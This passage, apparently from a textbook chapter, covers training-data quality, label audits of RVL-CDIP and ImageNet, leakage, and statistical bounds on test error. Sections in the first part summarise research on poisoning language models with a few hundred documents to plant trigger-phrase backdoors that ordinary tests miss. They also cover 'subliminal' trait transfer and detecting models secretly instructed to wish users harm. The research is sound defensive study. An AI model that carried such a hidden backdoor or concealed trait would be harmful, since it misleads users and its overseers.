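Documentation lets other people repeat the checks, though it does not find errors directly. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) describes two common formats. A *datasheet* records a data set's origin, contents, collection method and intended uses, and a *model card* summarises a model's training data and test results. Writing a datasheet during collection takes hours or days, and reconstructing one later can take far longer. Yalta and Yalta also note persistent gaps in what developers disclose about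 their training data.

### What the standards measure

ETSI defines 18 metrics, each with a formula or scoring method. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) sorts them into four groups: basic quality, such as completeness and accuracy; usability, such as whether the data are up to date and traceable; fairness; and privacy. ETSI applied eight of the metrics to the census data.

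| Metric | What ETSI calculated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of cells with a value | 99.1% |
| Uniqueness | Share of records that do not repeat another | 99.93% |
| Consistency | Share of records that obey two logical rules | 100% |
| Label quality | Share of right labels among people with capital gains over $50,000 | 100% |
| Coverage | Share of five racial categories that appear at all | 100% |
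| Representation bias | Share of women with high incomes, divided by the share of men | 0.36 |
| Anonymity | Smallest group with the same age, race, sex and country | 1 person |
| Confidentiality | Share of sensitive fields with masking or encryption | 0% |

The perfect score for label quality is based on 153 people whose capital gains alone put them over the $50,000 line. ETSI did not check the other 32,408 labels. The coverage score would still be 100% if four of the five racial categories had one member each. The low ratio for women may accurately reflect incomes in 1994. If so, it is a reason to use the data carefully rather than an error in them.

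Measuring the accuracy of the incomes would require something like tax records, which public data sets rarely include. ETSI concludes that inspecting a data set is not always enough to measure its quality. The scores are most useful for comparing versions of one data set or finding obvious faults early.

The international series ISO/IEC 5259 covers similar ground. Part 2 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, 2025, European edition) lists 23 characteristics of data quality, including accuracy, completeness and several that matter especially for machine learning, such as balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. Part 3 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*, 2024) sets requirements for managing data quality but deliberately defines no detailed methods or metrics. An organisation that follows it may therefore still have to decide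 for itself what level of quality is sufficient.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

These checks assume that faults are common enough to turn up in a sample or visible to someone who looks. *Data poisoning* is the deliberate planting of harmful examples in training data, and these examples can be both rare and hard to spot. An attacker may use them to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase.

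Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large language model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this by training models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

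For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If they were about as long as the others, a random sample of 3,460 documents would include at least one of them about once in 180 tries. An ordinary accuracy test would also miss the backdoor, because its questions don't contain the trigger.

The number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data, probably because their errors are consistent rather than random. All 250 documents teach the same wrong response to the trigger. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides almost no examples that contradict them.

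The experiment is a limited guide to real attacks. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In a related test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The researchers also tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more documents.

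The percentage of training text that is corrupted matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching models on clean and partly corrupted text and measured how much worse the models trained on corrupted text were at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the corrupted share of the text, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A quality filter that removes most of the corrupted text therefore protects general performance, but it protects against a backdoor only if too few poisoned documents remain to create one.

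### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A reader might notice a poisoned document because it contains something wrong. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in which the individual training examples look harmless. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes names cats when asked for its favourite animal, though neither the instruction nor the word "cat" appeared in the data from the teacher.

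*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the same effect in faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, not just in numbers. A preference for dolphins, for example, rose by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. Filtering out text about the trait therefore doesn't stop the effect.

Nief and colleagues think the danger is smaller than it first appeared. In their experiments the effect depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of new ones. The effect was strongest when that set was of medium size, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on context. In one case the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without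 them. However, Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when they trained OpenAI's models through the company's own service. OpenAI does not publish the details of its method, so it is unknown whether the same explanation holds there.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested a way to detect the hidden signal. The method used a language model that had not been trained as an assistant to compare how probable a set of outputs would be from an assistant that loves owls and from one that loves trains. With 30 lists of numbers at a time, this distinguished the two sources with an AUC of 0.96. Asking a model directly which assistant had written the lists gave an AUC of 0.61 to 0.68.

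The same approach separated the answers of a model secretly instructed to wish the user harm from those of a model without such instructions (AUC 0.94), even though Amram had filtered out anything visibly suspicious. It did less well at separating numbers generated by models instructed to love owls from those of a model with no special instructions (AUC 0.70). The auditor also has to guess the trait in advance and describe it.

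*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found traces of the trait in the parameter changes that the data would cause. The label-swap audit uses the same kind of information to find wrong labels. Auditors might eventually be able to examine these changes as well as the text.

For now, the most practical precaution may be to check where the training data came from. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests keeping track of which model generated the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. So far, there is clear evidence that traits transfer from the model that generated the data to the model trained on it only when both were built on the same base model. Results across different base models are mixed, so developers have most reason to check data from a model that shares a base with the one they are training.

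## A worked example: repairing a data set of 400,000 documents

The office's problem of telling invoices from letters has a public counterpart in RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos, invoices and résumés. It is the standard test for models that classify documents, and the best published accuracy on it is 98.8%. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited the whole set, repaired it and measured how much the scores changed. Of 34 papers they surveyed that report results on RVL-CDIP, 23 used no other data set to test document classification.

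### Pages from the tobacco lawsuits

For *Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Nets for Document Image Classification and Retrieval* (2015), Harley, Ufkes and Derpanis drew 25,000 pages for each category from an archive of about seven million documents that lawsuits against American tobacco companies had made public. They used 320,000 pages for training and 40,000 each for validation and testing. They warned that many documents in the archive had "missing or erroneous tags", but they published no definitions of the categories.

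Larson and Leach trace most of the set's faults to this origin. Somebody, probably library staff, tagged the documents later, and no written rule for the tagging has survived. The set is full of duplicates because the same page often entered the archive more than once and companies reuse forms. The companies stamped identification codes on the pages to track them in court. The documents all concern one industry and date from before 2006, and almost all are scans of paper.

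Nobody had removed personal data from the companies' files either. The auditors found it on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers, and replaced most of it with invented details before they measured anything else. In a check on 445 résumés, the replacements changed none of a classifier's predictions.

### Checking every label

Before counting the wrong labels, the team had to define each category. They read 1,000 training pages from each one and wrote definitions to fit what they found. Scanned cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the pages labelled "budget" and 3.8% of those labelled "invoice", so the team assigned cheques to "budget". Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years comparing all 400,000 pages with the definitions. The project lead rechecked every label the volunteers had marked as wrong or doubtful, and a sample of those they had marked as right.

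About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all pages, 5.2% fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Many of the errors were memos mislabelled as letters. They made up 84% of the 3,878 "letters" that received a new label.

These rates depend on definitions the auditors wrote, and they acknowledge that another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. Their annotators' agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages was substantial but far from perfect, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74. Under the auditors' definitions, the true error rate is more likely to be above 10.5% than below it, because the team's lead rechecked only some of the labels marked as right.

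A sample would have given a similar figure with much less work. *On Evaluation of Document Classification using RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Lim and Leach, 2023) had estimated the error rate at 8.1% from 16,000 training pages. The full review gives 9.0% when errors are counted the same way. The main benefit of the two years of work was the corrections themselves, with new labels for 15,366 pages.

### Why 98.8% is a warning

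Someone who followed the definitions perfectly could not score 98.8% on the original test. Of its 40,000 pages, 1,166 are labeled with the wrong category when another is right, so that person could score at most 97.1%. Another 2,511 pages fit no category, and the person could match their labels only by guessing how someone had filed them.

A model that scores 98.8% fails to match the recorded label on just 480 pages. Even if all 480 were among the 1,166, the model must have given the wrong category for at least 686 pages and been marked correct.

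Models can do this because the training labels contain the same errors. LayoutLMv3, a leading model that uses the words on a page, their positions and the page image, scored 94.8% in the audit. On the 1,166 pages, it predicted the old, wrong label 76% of the time and the right one 16% of the time. Near the top of the ranking, a higher score may therefore mean that a model reproduces more of the labeling errors. Successive versions of LayoutLM differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points, too little to show which version classifies documents better.

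### What confident learning missed

Confident learning, which flags labels that a model's predictions contradict, needs no annotators. Larson and Leach tried it on the test pages with 11 models trained on the original labels. It estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, whereas the human review had found 11.8% wrong or doubtful. Depending on the model, it flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that the reviewers had found wrong or doubtful, and about half of the labels it flagged were fine.

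The errors here were consistent, like the clerk's mistakes with handwritten invoices, and frequent enough that the models learned them and predicted the wrong labels with high confidence. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the 11 models by the original labels, found the fewest errors. Larson and Leach still recommend such tools for scattered mistakes, and note that their evidence against the tools comes from a single data set.

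### Duplicates, codes and text recognition

*Modular Multimodal Architecture for Document Classification* (2019) had already mentioned duplicate images across the training, validation and test sets. To count them, Larson and Leach used software to pick the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared fine details of the images and the text on them. They found a duplicate or near-duplicate in training for 35.2% of test pages. The share ranged from 2.0% for file folders to 82.2% for specifications.

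The team counted two copies of one form as near-duplicates even if they were filled in differently, because the layout largely determines the category. The software made no false matches on 1,472 pairs the team had judged by hand, but it missed about one true match in six, so 35.2% is probably too low. The validation set had almost the same rate, 35.4%. The duplicates must therefore be spread throughout the data set, so shuffling the pages into new training and test sets would not remove them.

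The identification codes appear on about 92% of pages. Documents with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type, possibly because companies kept them in the same files and numbered them together. On handwritten pages, 99.9% of the codes begin with a 5. A classifier that used only the codes and their positions on the page reached 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. The codes are a shortcut because they predict document type in this data set but don't appear on invoices from other sources.

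The last problem is how researchers use the set. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so anyone testing a model that reads text must first extract the words with software they choose. Larson and Leach trained the same models on text from Amazon's Textract and from Tesseract, a free program. Accuracy was 4.1 to 8.3 points higher with Textract, several times the difference between successive versions of LayoutLM. Only one of the 23 surveyed papers that relied on such software compared programs. The audit tested only two programs, so accuracy could vary more across a wider selection.

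### The repair

The team then retrained 13 models. To repair the labels, they corrected the 1,166 test pages whose right category was known and dropped 3,553 others that were ambiguous, doubtful or outside all the categories. They treated the training and validation pages the same way. They also dropped test pages with a detected duplicate in training, and erased the codes from all pages. The table shows how the scores of four of the models changed, in percentage points (some sums are off by 0.1 because of rounding).

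| Model | Original accuracy | Labels repaired | Duplicates removed | Codes removed | Sum of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image only) | 89.3% | +3.5 | −3.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| BERT (text only) | 92.3% | +3.3 | −3.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, positions and image) | 94.8% | +2.7 | −1.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Linear model (word frequencies and image features) | 93.1% | +4.0 | −2.5 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +2.9 |

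The gain from repairing the labels depended on retraining. When the team repaired only the test labels, LayoutLMv3's score fell by 0.2 points, because predictions that matched the old errors no longer counted as correct.

The drop after removing duplicates could mean that the remaining pages are harder. To check, the team used models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP and whose only information about the categories was their names. The scores of five image classifiers and one text model changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points, so the pages don't seem to be harder. The check is less clear for text, because the scores of four large language models changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points.

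Erasing the codes only from the test pages lowered the image models' scores by 3.1 to 4.8 points, and the score of a public model called Donut fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. But models that had also trained without the codes lost at most 1.0 point, so models could do nearly as well without the codes but had used them when they were present. With test-only erasure, image models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on the 3,553 pages that the team dropped, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others. The codes had mostly helped models reproduce labels that nothing else on the page supported.

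That is one reason the combined effect differs from the sum of the three separate effects, because the codes add little once the labels are repaired. The bigger reason is that test pages without a duplicate had more wrong or doubtful labels, 13.1% compared with 9.4%. Part of the loss from removing duplicates was therefore due to bad labels, and it disappeared when the team repaired them. With all three repairs, every model scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than the sum of the separate effects would give.

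The net gain was 0.9 to 2.9 points. This doesn't measure how much the models improved, because the repaired test has 23,132 pages instead of 40,000 and excludes the ambiguous ones. The team also couldn't undo the initial training of LayoutLMv3 and two other models on the full tobacco archive, which included the test pages with their codes.

### Documents from elsewhere

A fairer test of the repair uses documents from other sources. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (2022) introduced a set of 1,002 such pages from 12 of the 16 categories. Most of the pages are modern and were created on a computer.

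Training on the corrected labels helped all 13 models on these pages. *Revising RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported an average gain of 8.1 points. In the later audit, the seven image models improved from 61–71% to 73–87%, but they were still 9.0 to 19.7 points less accurate than on the corrected RVL-CDIP test, because better labels had not prepared them for how modern documents look. LayoutLM, LayoutLMv3 and the linear model, which all use text along with positions or images, came within 0.3 points of their accuracy on that test, at about 97%. Of the three models that use only text, two were still 3.5 and 4.0 points below their accuracy on that test, and the third, a simpler linear model that uses only word frequencies, was 7.7 points below.

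LayoutLMv3 gained 13.4 points, almost all of them on handwritten pages. It recognised at most 31% of these before the repair and 93% after. Of the 1,002 pages, 176 are handwritten, so an office that receives a smaller share of handwriting should expect a smaller gain.

The original test score was a poor guide to performance on these documents. SigLIP 2, a general-purpose image model that was not trained on RVL-CDIP, scored 54.0% on the original test but 93.1% on the outside pages, higher than any of the image models trained on the set. The outside pages are probably easier in one respect, because the team included only clear examples of each category.

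The 2022 study also introduced 2,915 documents that belong to none of the 16 categories, such as court filings and sheet music. A model should have low confidence in any label it gives them. Larson and Leach retrained nine models on the corrected labels, and all nine became more confident about these documents on average. Most also became better at separating them from documents that do belong, because their confidence in those rose too. But at a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the documents that belong, even the best retrained model accepted 48% of those that don't. During the repair, the team had removed the training pages that fitted no category instead of labelling them "none of these", so the models had no examples of what to reject.

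## Measuring accuracy on held-out data

Held-out data give a guarantee about accuracy only if the test cases are i.i.d. draws from the population the model will be used on, the developers fix the model before using those cases, and the labels are correct. Researchers tested their RVL-CDIP models on pages kept out of training, but the scores were still misleading because the dataset contained duplicates and wrong labels.

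### Why unseen cases give a guarantee

Training accuracy can't be trusted because the training pages shaped the model, which may have overfitted them. The test pages had no influence on the model. If its true error rate is 5%, each independent test page has a 5% chance of producing an error, however the model works internally. The number of errors in 1,000 pages then has the same distribution as the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time.

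Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives bounds on the true error rate from this comparison. The simpler one is a one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. With confidence 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2*n*) ).

For 1,000 pages and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The formula is wasteful when errors are rare, because it allows for as much random variation as a model with a 50% error rate would show. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, avoids this. If the model makes *k* errors in *n* cases, the bound is the largest *p* for which

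Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*j*) ≥ δ,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. In words, it is the highest true error rate at which a result this good would still turn up at least 5% of the time.

The office wants to claim an error rate of at most 7%, and its model made 50 errors in 1,000 pages. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 8.9%, which is too high to support the claim, but the exact upper bound of 6.3% supports it.

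Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the measured rate plus or minus two standard deviations. When a model makes no errors on the test, that interval has zero width, even though a perfect score on, say, 20 cases does not prove that the model is perfect.

Neither bound depends on the training data. Two models that make the same number of errors on a sound test get the same guarantee, even if one was trained on carefully labelled data and the other on carelessly labelled data. Good training data make a model more likely to pass, but they don't replace the test.

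### How many cases a claim needs

If a model makes no errors in *n* cases, the exact upper bound on its error rate is 1 − δ^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). So 300 cases without an error support a claim that the error rate is at most about 1%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and more if the model makes any.

| Claimed error rate (95% confidence) | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
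|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

To pass such a test reliably, a model has to be much better than the claim. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% makes no errors on 300 cases only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few errors gives it a better chance of passing, but the office must choose the size in advance. If it keeps adding pages and stops as soon as the error rate looks low enough, the guarantee no longer holds. No test of practical size can confirm much lower failure rates, such as one in a million.

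For a measure such as sensitivity, only the cases with the condition count towards the sample size. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) re-examined a model for predicting civil wars whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks. The model's reported AUC was 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than those it was meant to outperform.

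### Bounds from the training data alone

The model can't learn from pages held out for testing, so theorists have looked for guarantees that need only the training set. Such a bound has to account for how training picked the model. Suppose it picked from *M* candidates fixed before anyone saw the data. The chance that at least one of them has a misleadingly low training error is at most *M* times the chance for a single candidate, so ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's bound becomes ln(*M*/δ). A model with only 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible versions, so with 8,000 training pages the margin is 83 percentage points. For a million parameters, the bound exceeds 100%, which makes it *vacuous*.

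*VC theory*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, counts the different ways a family of models can label the data, not the models themselves. A family's *VC dimension* is the largest number of cases for which it can produce every possible set of labels. A VC bound is useful only when the training cases greatly outnumber this dimension. Large neural networks can fit even random labels on their whole training set, and *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes VC bounds for them as vacuous or impossible to compute.

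*PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") charge less for models that seemed plausible in advance. Before seeing the data, the analyst spreads a total weight of 1 over all possible models. This weighting is the *prior*, *P*. Training produces a new weighting, *Q*, and with confidence 1 − δ,

average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / (2*n*) ),

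where the averages are over *Q*, and KL(*Q*‖*P*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *Q* has moved from *P*. If the prior favours models with short descriptions and *Q* puts all its weight on one model, the divergence is roughly that model's compressed size in bits, multiplied by ln 2. A model that fits the training data well and compresses to a tiny file therefore gets a tight bound.

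Most networks don't compress that far, so Bazinet and colleagues computed a bound for a simpler stand-in and added an allowance for how often the real network disagreed with it on unlabelled images. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network whose test error was 5.84%. At 99% confidence, the bound was 28% with a PAC-Bayes stand-in and 35% with a compressed one. An older type of bound, based on the size of the network's parameters, was about 4 × 10²¹%. The exact binomial bound from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would be about 6.4%.

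The bounds are much tighter when training changes the model very little. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted language models to judge whether another model's output is safe. They kept each original model fixed, so the bound penalised only the changes, which in one configuration took up 80 bits for a model with eight billion parameters. With 300,567 training examples, the best reported bound for the smallest Llama model was 22.6%, and the test error was 21.3%. With 792 examples, the bound was 39.4% and the test error was 20.4%. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning always gave vacuous bounds, although on the largest data set its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than that of the most compact method.

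These bounds also require that the original model had no access to the training examples, which is hard to confirm for a model trained on web text. They are also rarely tighter than a bound computed from a test set. On the two smallest data sets, Lamb and colleagues found that holding out about 10% of the examples was enough to get a tighter bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) similarly found that, with little data, the best PAC-Bayes bounds could compete with a looser kind of test-set bound but not with the exact binomial one.

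Theorists also hoped such bounds would explain why large networks predict well on new cases. *Position* (2025), a critique of these measures, argues that a leading compression bound does not. Compressing the network raises its training error considerably, and that error determines the bound more than any measure of the network's complexity does.

### Reusing a test set

Suppose the office tries 1,000 versions of its model on the same 1,000 test pages and installs the best. If it listed all the versions beforehand, the allowance for *M* candidates applies again, with *M* = 1,000. Hoeffding's margin grows from 3.9 to 7.0 points. If the best version made 50 errors, the exact bound rises from 6.3% to 8.2%, and the office can no longer claim an error rate of at most 7%. The margin grows slowly with the number of versions, reaching only 9.2 points for a million.

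Developers usually design the next version using the scores of earlier ones, rather than working from such a list, and this can inflate test scores far more. Imagine 1,000 models that label every page by tossing a coin. The best of them will score about 55% on the test pages. Suppose someone looks at all 1,000 scores, reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, and has all the models vote on each page. The vote will be right on about 79% of the test pages but only 50% of new ones.

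*The Ladder* (2015) describes an attack of this kind on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. It works because each score reveals a little about the test labels, and the vote combines that information. The final model depends on which of the 1,000 coin-tossers happened to do well, so it is one of 2^1,000 possible combinations, and the bound has to allow for all of them. For *k* scores, the worst-case bias is on the order of √(*k*/*n*), according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), compared with √(ln *k*/*n*) for a fixed list.

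Careful developers can do the same thing by accident. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 features, all of them random noise. The analyst kept 500 features that correlated with the label in both sets, which looks like a sensible precaution, and combined them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the test set was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

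Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, puts an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the test data.

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm computes its accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with some random noise added, the analyst sees only the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, the analyst sees the test accuracy with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget.
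4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The analyst therefore learns something new about the test set only when a model has overfitted the training set, and the noise hides the effect of any single test case. The method comes from *differential privacy*, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. The required size of the test set grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, provided few of the models overfit. In the noise experiment, the method prevented the false 63% result. However, Dwork and colleagues ran it with looser settings than their proof requires, and its answers could be off by up to 4 points.

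### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In theory, then, years of competition on one public test set could make its scores meaningless. Researchers had tuned image classifiers for years against the same photographs from ImageNet, a collection showing 1,000 kinds of object. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

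The pattern of those drops suggests that they did not come from overfitting to the old test. Developers of later models had seen more scores on the old photographs, so if reusing the old test had caused the drops, later models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

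Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for the same problem in over one hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly check their progress against a public leaderboard (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Developers who are trying to build a good model apparently overfit far less than the worst case allows. A large number of classes also helps, because it lowers the maximum overfitting that even a deliberate attack can cause.

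The drop on ImageNet is too large to be due to chance, because the new test set has 10,000 photographs, which gives a sampling margin of only about 1 point. The new photographs must have differed from the old ones in ways that the written procedure didn't control. A public test can therefore be reliable for choosing the better model without giving a good estimate of how often that model will be wrong.

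### Leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan use *leakage* broadly, to mean any fault in collecting, sampling or preparing data that creates a link between inputs and answers that does not exist in the population of interest. They distinguish eight types.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not separate | No test set | A team reports accuracy on its training cases |
| | Joint preparation | Software fills gaps in training records using averages that include test records |
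| | Joint choice of features | A team picks the most predictive genes from all patients, then splits the data |
| | Duplicates | The same page appears in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs |
| Test set from the wrong population | Test data from before the training data | A model trained on 2020 "predicts" 2015 |
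| | Dependent cases | Tissue images from one patient appear in both sets |
| | Biased sampling | A study of autism leaves out the borderline cases |

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is research on predicting civil wars, in which several papers reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. They found 12 papers that had a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Four contained leakage, the same four that had claimed an advantage for complex models. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had misused a data set whose missing values had been filled in that way, and one had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. When the errors were corrected, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers, and in the fourth the AUC advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

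Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the project's website, notes that nobody could have caught these errors from the papers alone, without the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a 21-question "model info sheet" to argue that the training and test sets are separate, that every feature is legitimate and that the test population is the right one.

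In 2023, the two researchers drew on earlier reviews to count 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024, the list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, and they call even that a vast underestimate in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*. The counts don't show what share of all research is affected, because they come from reviews that searched for errors, and the results of those reviews vary widely. One found problems in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, and another in 156 of 171 papers on law. When a paper has leakage, the reported test doesn't support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

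### Splitting by patient, site or time

A random split of the records is often the cause of leakage between dependent cases. The right way to split depends on the claim.

- For a claim about new patients, all records of any one patient go into the same set.
- For a claim about new hospitals, the developers hold out whole hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan mention pneumonia models that failed on images from another hospital because of subtle differences in how each hospital produced its images.
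- For a claim about next year, the developers train on cases from before a certain date and test on later ones.

A claim about next year's patients at new hospitals needs all three at once. A random split is acceptable if the same dependence will exist when the model is used. For example, if the office will only receive post from its present 40 suppliers, it can put pages from each supplier in both the training and test sets.

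A company that expects new suppliers has to hold out all the pages from some suppliers, and its test may then contain far less evidence than the page count suggests. Suppose the 1,000 test pages come from 40 suppliers, and the model gets either all of a supplier's pages right or all of them wrong. The test then has only 40 independent cases. If the model makes no errors, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 7.2% of suppliers. With 1,000 independent pages and no errors, it could have claimed an error rate of at most 0.3%.

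Proteins from the same family resemble one another, so a test of a model that predicts what proteins do should put each family entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. In other fields, developers can't split the data this way because nobody knows which cases are related.

### Wrong answers in the test set

The measured error rate is the share of test pages where the model's prediction differs from the recorded label. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the model's real error rate on those pages can be up to 2 percentage points higher or lower than the measured one, so with a measured rate of 5%, the real rate could be anywhere from 3% to 7%. Testing more pages with labels from the same source doesn't narrow that range.

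In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues audited ten widely used test sets and showed that label errors can change which model ranks first. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked the labels of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs against two independent human relabellings. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of the photographs according to one relabelling, in which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and for 15.7% according to the other. The two relabellings agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of the photographs. In CIFAR-10, 0.8% of the labels are wrong.

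Label errors are concentrated among the photographs that models get wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers and found 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict on the label, 61% were mislabelled. By these figures, roughly a fifth of all mislabelled photographs were misclassified by all 66 classifiers, compared with under 2% of correctly labelled ones. On the test set that Recht and colleagues built, the corresponding share of wrong labels was 67%.

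A harder test built by keeping the cases that current models fail can contain many wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and for 32% of the photographs it took from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers is correct. ImageNet-A also kept cases that models fail, but its builders had people select clear photographs of single objects. About 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. Correcting the labels in the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard changed the best model's accuracy by only about 1 point and moved the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking.

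In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong answers in the answer keys of seven language-model benchmarks, which contain 20,986 questions in total. They adapted a method for analysing school exams that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. On a sound question, stronger candidates match the answer key more often, so they gave 114 models the same questions and flagged the questions on which stronger models matched the key less often.

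Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong answer or no single right one, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer. A language model made the final judgment based on the outputs of several strong models, so an error that those models share could be mistaken for an error in the answer key. Some answers are almost certainly wrong, though, such as a preferred answer on business etiquette which stated that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came unchanged from older benchmarks whose questions the newer ones reused.

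One model, trained to score the answers of other models, agreed with the answer key on 78% of the questions where the key was wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Like LayoutLMv3, which repeated the wrong labels of RVL-CDIP, it may have learned the errors themselves, either because benchmark questions got into its training data (contamination) or because its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which from the answers alone.

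At 30 seconds a page, an expert can check the office's 1,000 test labels in a little over eight hours. The expert has to check the 50 pages on which the model and the label disagree, and also the other 950 or at least a random sample of them. If the expert checked only the 50, each correction would either lower the measured error or leave it unchanged, and pages on which the model and the clerk made the same mistake would still count as correct.

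## Testing for shortcuts and for behaviour the data leave open

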